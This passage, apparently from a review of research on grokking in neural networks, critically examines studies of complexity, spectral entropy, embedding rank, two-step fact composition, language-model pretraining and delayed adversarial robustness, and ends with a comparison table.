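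The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No procedure can compute it in general, but the size of a compressed file is an upper limit. Compressing a network's weights directly is not very informative, because they are full of random noise left over from initialization and training, which doesn't compress.

DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network first, by rounding its weights and replacing its weight matrices with approximations built from fewer independent patterns. They accepted a simplified version only if its training loss stayed within a set distance of the original's. They searched for the version that compressed best and used its compressed file size as the estimate of complexity. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler compression methods.

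They applied this to transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with regularization, complexity rose during memorization and fell during generalization. Without regularization, the networks never generalized and their complexity stayed high. The rise and fall also appeared when they allowed larger or smaller changes in the loss.

The result is consistent with a rule replacing stored answers, but the evidence has weaknesses. The main plots show networks trained with a penalty that directly favours simple weight matrices, and the compression method exploits the same kind of simplicity, so part of the fall may come from the penalty. A cruder estimate, based on rounding alone, did not show the pattern for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay. The comparison also includes no network that generalized without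 regularization, so it can't separate the effect of generalizing from that of regularization.

A fall in complexity also doesn't show when the new computation arrived. Complexity may peak while the network holds both memorized answers and a working rule, and fall only once the network discards the memorized answers. DeMoss and colleagues call a change in complexity the central mechanism behind grokking, but it may result from this cleanup, after the important change has already happened.

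### Grokking as a passage to understanding

Two recent philosophical papers give the change a larger meaning. One of them, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, starts from the idea that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are connected. The opposite extreme is "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that imitates intelligence by looking up replies in a huge table. Beckmann and Queloz say a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They present grokking as a first sign that training can produce such mechanisms, and cite the fall in complexity as support.

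In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Vladimír Havlík argues that nobody can calculate the jump from memorizing to understanding in advance from the small changes that lead to it. He also doubts that a mechanistic explanation could explain away the emergence, because nobody can deduce what a complex network will do from a description of each neuron.

Both papers describe the change as sudden, but the Fourier circuit grows slowly and the critical dimension falls early, which is evidence against that. A gradual change can still end in something different, though. A town that replaces its gas lamps with electric ones street by street over ten years has both for most of the decade, yet it ends up with a different kind of lighting. Similarly, a network can pass through mixtures of memorizing and generalizing, as in semi-grokking, and still finish with another way of computing its answers.

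This reply leaves most of Beckmann and Queloz's argument intact, because they define principled understanding by the circuit a model ends up with, not by how quickly it appeared. Havlík's argument relies more on the jump. His doubt about mechanistic explanation also doesn't hold for the small transformers in which Nanda and colleagues traced the method of addition from the embeddings to the scores. It may still hold for large language models, which are his main subject.

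Whether the new computation counts as understanding is harder to settle. Beckmann and Queloz connect understanding with the ability to cope with new circumstances, but a network trained modulo 113 has symbols for only 113 numbers and can't be given a different modulus. Ungrokking also fits their view poorly. A network that has learned the whole table can go back to memorizing when it trains on a small part of it, whereas a person who understands addition doesn't lose the ability by practising fewer sums. Beckmann and Queloz do allow that sophisticated and crude mechanisms can exist side by side in one model, and say this matters for how far people can trust it.

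## Cases in which the three properties separate

Linear models can have a long delay without learning new features, and Yildirim's restricted transformers learned the wave-based solution without a delay. In some other experiments, the representation changes while test accuracy stays flat, or keeps changing long after test accuracy has risen. In others, a network generalizes late using a method it already had.

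### A representation that changes without generalizing

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to follow the representation during training with a single number. They recorded the activations just before the output layer for 512 training pairs and measured how much these vary in each direction. If direction *k* holds a share *p*ₖ of the variance, and there are *d* directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

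H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

*H* is 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. With 128 directions, an *H* of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 equally strong directions, and an *H* of 0.61 to about 19.

Their main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Over ten seeds, the networks fitted their training pairs within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99% test accuracy. During this delay, *H* fell from about 0.78 to 0.61. In repeat runs, the leading directions also matched waves of the sum *a* + *b* increasingly closely during the delay. Both changes lasted for most of the delay. This agrees with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues found, but fits poorly with the "phase transition" in the title.

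In Truong and colleagues' experiments, entropy averaged 0.609 at the moment of grokking. They describe this value as a critical threshold that entropy crosses before generalization in every run, but individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalized while still above it. The reported warning time of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, which requires entropy to fall by more than 0.05 within five measurements. On the composition of permutations, only five of ten runs met this criterion before grokking. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to how quickly those networks grokked.

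To test whether the fall in entropy affects generalization, researchers interfered with it by replacing each pair's activations, at every step, with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another pair's. The average time to generalize rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. In another 30 runs, they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the undisturbed networks. Of these runs, 28 generalized, after 22,664 steps on average, so a change in the norm can't explain the extra delay. They conclude that the fall in entropy is the main driver of generalization.

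This conclusion is too strong. Mixing unrelated activations shrinks the variance by about the same factor in every direction (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), which leaves *H* unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only by changing how the network trains, which may have other effects too. The paper acknowledges possible side effects on the gradients and the optimizer. It also reports both that mixing kept entropy from falling below the threshold and that all ten networks in the first version of the experiment eventually generalized. If both statements are right, networks can generalize without crossing the threshold.

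A fall in entropy isn't sufficient for generalization either. On addition modulo 41, an MLP network without attention fitted its training pairs within 500 steps, and the entropy of its representation then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task generalized after about 1,600 steps. The MLP network's activations had concentrated in a few directions, but these were almost uncorrelated with the waves that solve the task (the highest correlation was 0.052). A large change in a summary of the representation therefore doesn't establish that a network has found a new algorithm, let alone one that works on unseen pairs.

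Truong and colleagues suggest that attention explains the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because MLPs, which have no attention, generalized on modular addition in Tang and colleagues' work and in another 2026 paper by the entropy study's lead author.

### A representation that keeps changing after the jump

That paper, Truong (2026), *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examines whether the representation at the moment of grokking is the final one. Its main measure is the effective rank of the embeddings, which uses the same kind of entropy but expresses it as a number of directions. An effective rank of 7 means the embeddings are as spread out as if they used seven equally strong directions. Some of the tests also used the participation ratio and the stable rank, two other estimates of how many directions matter. The audit did not measure loops or local dimension, so it doesn't directly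 test the topological results.

Truong trained MLP networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding their weight norm at various multiples of the usual value. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, the effective rank of the embeddings was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90%, and about 7 at the end of training. The effective rank can't exceed 59, the number of embeddings. These networks therefore answered most unseen pairs correctly while their embeddings still used nearly every available direction, although a circuit with five frequencies needs only ten.

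The embeddings came close to their final rank about 18,000 steps after grokking on addition and 17,000 steps after grokking on multiplication. These lags are about as long as the networks took to grok. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* therefore disputes a claim by Yunis and colleagues that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as their test loss drops.

The size of the lag depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalization, 87% of the fall in effective rank happened before grokking. Adding only layer normalization reduced this to 25%. Truong suspected that the cause was the network's insensitivity to the scale of its inputs, and specified in advance which results would count against this idea. In a transformer that only rescaled its embeddings, 90% of the fall happened before grokking, which ruled the idea out. The comparison used few seeds, so the direction of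 the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

These results make it risky to compare networks by a single measurement taken at grokking. The effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value in the MLP networks, and about 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers trained for long enough. Networks with similar ranks at grokking can also end far apart. One held at its usual norm and another held 5% above it had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking, but ended at 42 and 12. Even a late measurement can mislead, because some networks with weak weight decay settled at a rank of about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later.

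Truong doesn't name any published study whose conclusion this reverses. DeMoss and colleagues and Tang and colleagues followed their measures throughout training, which avoids the problem. The problem is more likely to affect the spectral-entropy study, because its thresholds are averages taken at the moment of grokking. The study attributes the higher threshold for permutations (0.655, against about 0.59 to 0.61 for modular arithmetic) to the complexity of the task. But in its ten main runs, entropy fell by another 0.039 on average after grokking, so the difference between tasks might not be the same in the finished networks. Bi and colleagues stopped training at 40,000 steps, when some of their networks may have generalized but not finished concentrating their activations.

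The late compression changes the representation when accuracy is already near its maximum. It could be removing remnants that no longer affect the answers. The audit doesn't establish this, because it measured how many directions the embeddings use without testing which ones the answers depend on.

### Late generalization along an existing path

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied a task in which a network must combine two facts. If it has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to output the year Barack's wife was born. To do this in a single pass, it has to find the intermediate entity (Michelle) and then look up her birth year.

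The experiment used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The network trained on all the single facts, but the two-step questions in its training set used only 95% of them. The test consisted of two-step questions about the other 5%. The network was a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so the second lookup can use the same parameters as the first. Ordinary transformers usually fail this test because they look up the first fact in early layers, and their later layers haven't learned to look up the second.

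Unlike in modular addition, no rule here predicts the single facts, so the network has to memorize and keep them, and only the method of combining them can generalize.

He and colleagues decoded the activations of the middle layers to see which entity they represented. The network fitted its training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct intermediate entity began to appear in those activations on test questions. The network's final answers to these questions became reliable only after about a million steps. Here too, the network had learned part of the computation long before test accuracy finished rising.

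For comparison, they gave another network extra two-step training questions, each combining a reserved fact with an ordinary one, but still withheld the combinations used in the test. This network learned to answer the test questions within 300,000 training steps, and whenever it was right, the correct intermediate entity was present in its middle layers. He and colleagues conclude that the long-trained network built the two-step path early, for facts that often appeared in two-step questions, and then slowly connected the remaining facts to it, rather than acquiring a new way of reasoning late in training.

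If this is right, the network generalized late by extending a method it already used. However, the evidence that the two networks follow "identical" paths shows only that both pass through the same intermediate entity. They could still differ in how they find it or what they do next. A stronger test would be to remove the entity from the activations and check whether the answers change.

In another variation, the extra training questions used the reserved facts only in the second step. The accuracy curve again looked like grokking, but when the network answered correctly, decoding its middle layers did not yield the correct intermediate entity. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The network may have answered some other way, or it may have represented the entity in a form that the decoding method missed. Either way, the late rise in test accuracy was not enough to identify the computation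 behind it.

The difference mattered when the networks had to learn 2,000 new facts. Networks with the two-step path could soon answer questions that used a new fact in the first step and an old one in the second. The "fake" one memorized the new facts but could not combine them with the old. When the second step needed a new fact, the networks with the path found the right intermediate entity but still failed. To answer these questions, they needed another long period of training, or many more examples that combined the new facts. The network with the extra questions did as well with the new facts as the one that had grokked, so the long delay brought no advantage.

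This evidence does not show that networks build the Fourier algorithm early and then only extend it. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer fitted its training pairs without relying on the key frequencies, whereas the two-step network seems to have used its path on training questions from early on.

### Pretraining a language model

Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they have no long period of repeated training on examples they have already fitted. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, still looked for grokking in this setting, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them.

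They counted a training sample as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalization with benchmark questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry, after lightly fine-tuning each checkpoint to follow instructions. Benchmark performance began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized a certain number of samples, and this number was much larger for mathematics and programming than for common sense and chemistry. They found no moment at which the model as a whole grokked.

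They do report "local grokking", in which performance on a group of test questions leaps some time after the loss on a related group of training samples has settled. But they grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, and any group sorted this way will show a leap. If a model learns one new question at each of ten checkpoints, its overall accuracy rises in a straight line, even though each question goes from wrong to right in a single step. The study also had only ten checkpoints, so a rapid rise would look the same as one that took a tenth of the training run.

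The delay is also hard to interpret. A model can reach a low loss on a sample before training on it, which would count as generalization in other studies. Li and colleagues recognize this and reserve "generalization" for performance on new tasks. The delay they measure is therefore between two different kinds of task, whereas in modular addition the training and test pairs come from the same table.

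The model's internal routing changed after the loss had settled. Related samples within a domain came to pass through more similar sequences of experts, though routes in the final layer became more varied. Route similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, but the correlation was measured over at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate. The study is reasonable evidence that a language model can keep reorganizing and improving while its loss on some samples stays flat. It doesn't show that the improvement is sudden or that the model acquires a new algorithm.

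### Delayed robustness in image networks

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found a different kind of late improvement, in resistance to adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. The researchers trained ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with ordinary starting weights. The network began to resist adversarial examples after about 10,000 steps, and by step 200,000 it was almost as accurate on them as on unaltered test images. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness, and found it in several other image networks and a small language model.

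To explain the improvement in robustness, researchers measured how finely the network divides the space of possible inputs. Many networks compute a function that is linear within each region of this space and changes at the region's boundaries. The local complexity of an input is roughly the number of boundaries that pass close to it. During training, this number fell, rose and fell again. In the final fall, the boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered where the network switches from one answer to another. A small change to an image then crossed fewer boundaries, and robustness improved.

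Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the observation with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and extended it to the language model Pythia 160M. They link the change to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest and push inputs away from the boundaries. When they set the four largest activations in a small language model to zero, the share of its predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%, and local complexity nearly quadrupled. Setting four random activations to zero had little effect.

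This removal test is better evidence than a correlation, but removing the massive activations also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so they do more than protect against attacks. The larger model, Pythia, was also only slightly robust, with about 7% of its predictions surviving an attack even when its activations were intact.

Robustness does improve after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off, but the improvement isn't sudden in the ResNet18 run, where it took roughly 190,000 of the 200,000 steps. Humayun and colleagues call the movement of the boundaries a phase transition, but they did not test whether it sharpens in larger systems. A simpler division of the input space also doesn't show that a network recognizes images by a new method. The "always" in their title is too strong, because they report that grokking does not happen with batch normalization, a standard component of ResNet18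 that they removed.

The word "grokking" has changed its meaning in both settings. The image networks did well on ordinary test images early, and their late improvement was only on images altered to fool them. The language model improved on tasks unlike its training objective. These cases resemble modular addition in that one measure keeps improving after another has stopped, but that is a much broader category than grokking in the original sense.

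### Whether a rare effect is worth studying

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a position paper by Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, classes grokking as an edge case that rarely concerns people who train models for practical use. They note that it appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and that researchers have typically needed unusually large initial weights to produce it elsewhere. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite Pope, who worried in a 2023 review of several grokking papers that such simplified domains would produce "biased results that don't generalize to more realistic setups."

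The pretraining study doesn't answer this objection, because it found no grokking across the model as a whole, and the local grokking it reported depends on how it grouped the questions. Delayed robustness occurs with ordinary starting weights and ordinary photographs, but Jeffares and van der Schaar treat it as an extension of the original idea.

They also criticize explanations that are designed for one phenomenon and fit nothing else. As a parody, they counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters and showed that this count tracks test performance during grokking, though there is no reason to think that more prime parameters would improve a network. The criticism applies to any measure that researchers choose because it changes when grokking occurs. For example, spectral entropy tracked grokking in one transformer, but it collapsed in an MLP that never generalized.

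Even so, Jeffares and van der Schaar don't recommend abandoning the subject. A rare effect can help test general theories of learning, especially when the experiments are cheap enough for almost anyone to repeat. Work on grokking has already led researchers to look for internal measures of progress, and to find and fix a numerical instability in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Some critics say that nobody can know in advance which research will prove useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

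The test-bed argument is convincing for claims about what *can* happen. One small transformer is enough to refute the belief that a network has stopped learning whenever its test accuracy is flat. But it can't show how often large models keep learning while their test accuracy is flat, or whether their abilities arise in the same way. Answering those questions requires measurements on large models.

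The table lists the cases in this section alongside four from earlier sections. "Not measured" means the experiment provides no usable evidence on that property.

| Case | Delay | Steep rise | New representation or algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in test loss | Yes, formed gradually before the rise |
| Linear student and teacher (Levi and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
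| Restricted transformer, addition modulo 113 (Yildirim) | No | Not measured | Yes, wave-based solution |
| Tiny transformer, addition modulo 10 (Ootani) | Little | Yes | Not measured |
| MLP network, addition modulo 41 (Truong and colleagues) | Never generalized | No rise | Activations concentrated, but not on the useful waves |
| MLP networks, arithmetic modulo 59 (Truong) | Yes | Not measured | Embeddings still compressing after the rise; algorithm not measured |
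| Two-step questions, ordinary training (He and colleagues) | Yes | Not measured | Apparently an existing path extended to more facts |
| Two-step questions, "fake grokking" (He and colleagues) | Yes | Not measured | Expected path not found; actual method unknown |
| Language-model pretraining (Li and colleagues) | Varies by domain, between different tasks | Not measured | Routing changed; algorithm not measured |
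| Robustness of ResNet18 (Humayun and colleagues) | Yes, on adversarial examples only | No | Region boundaries moved; algorithm not measured |
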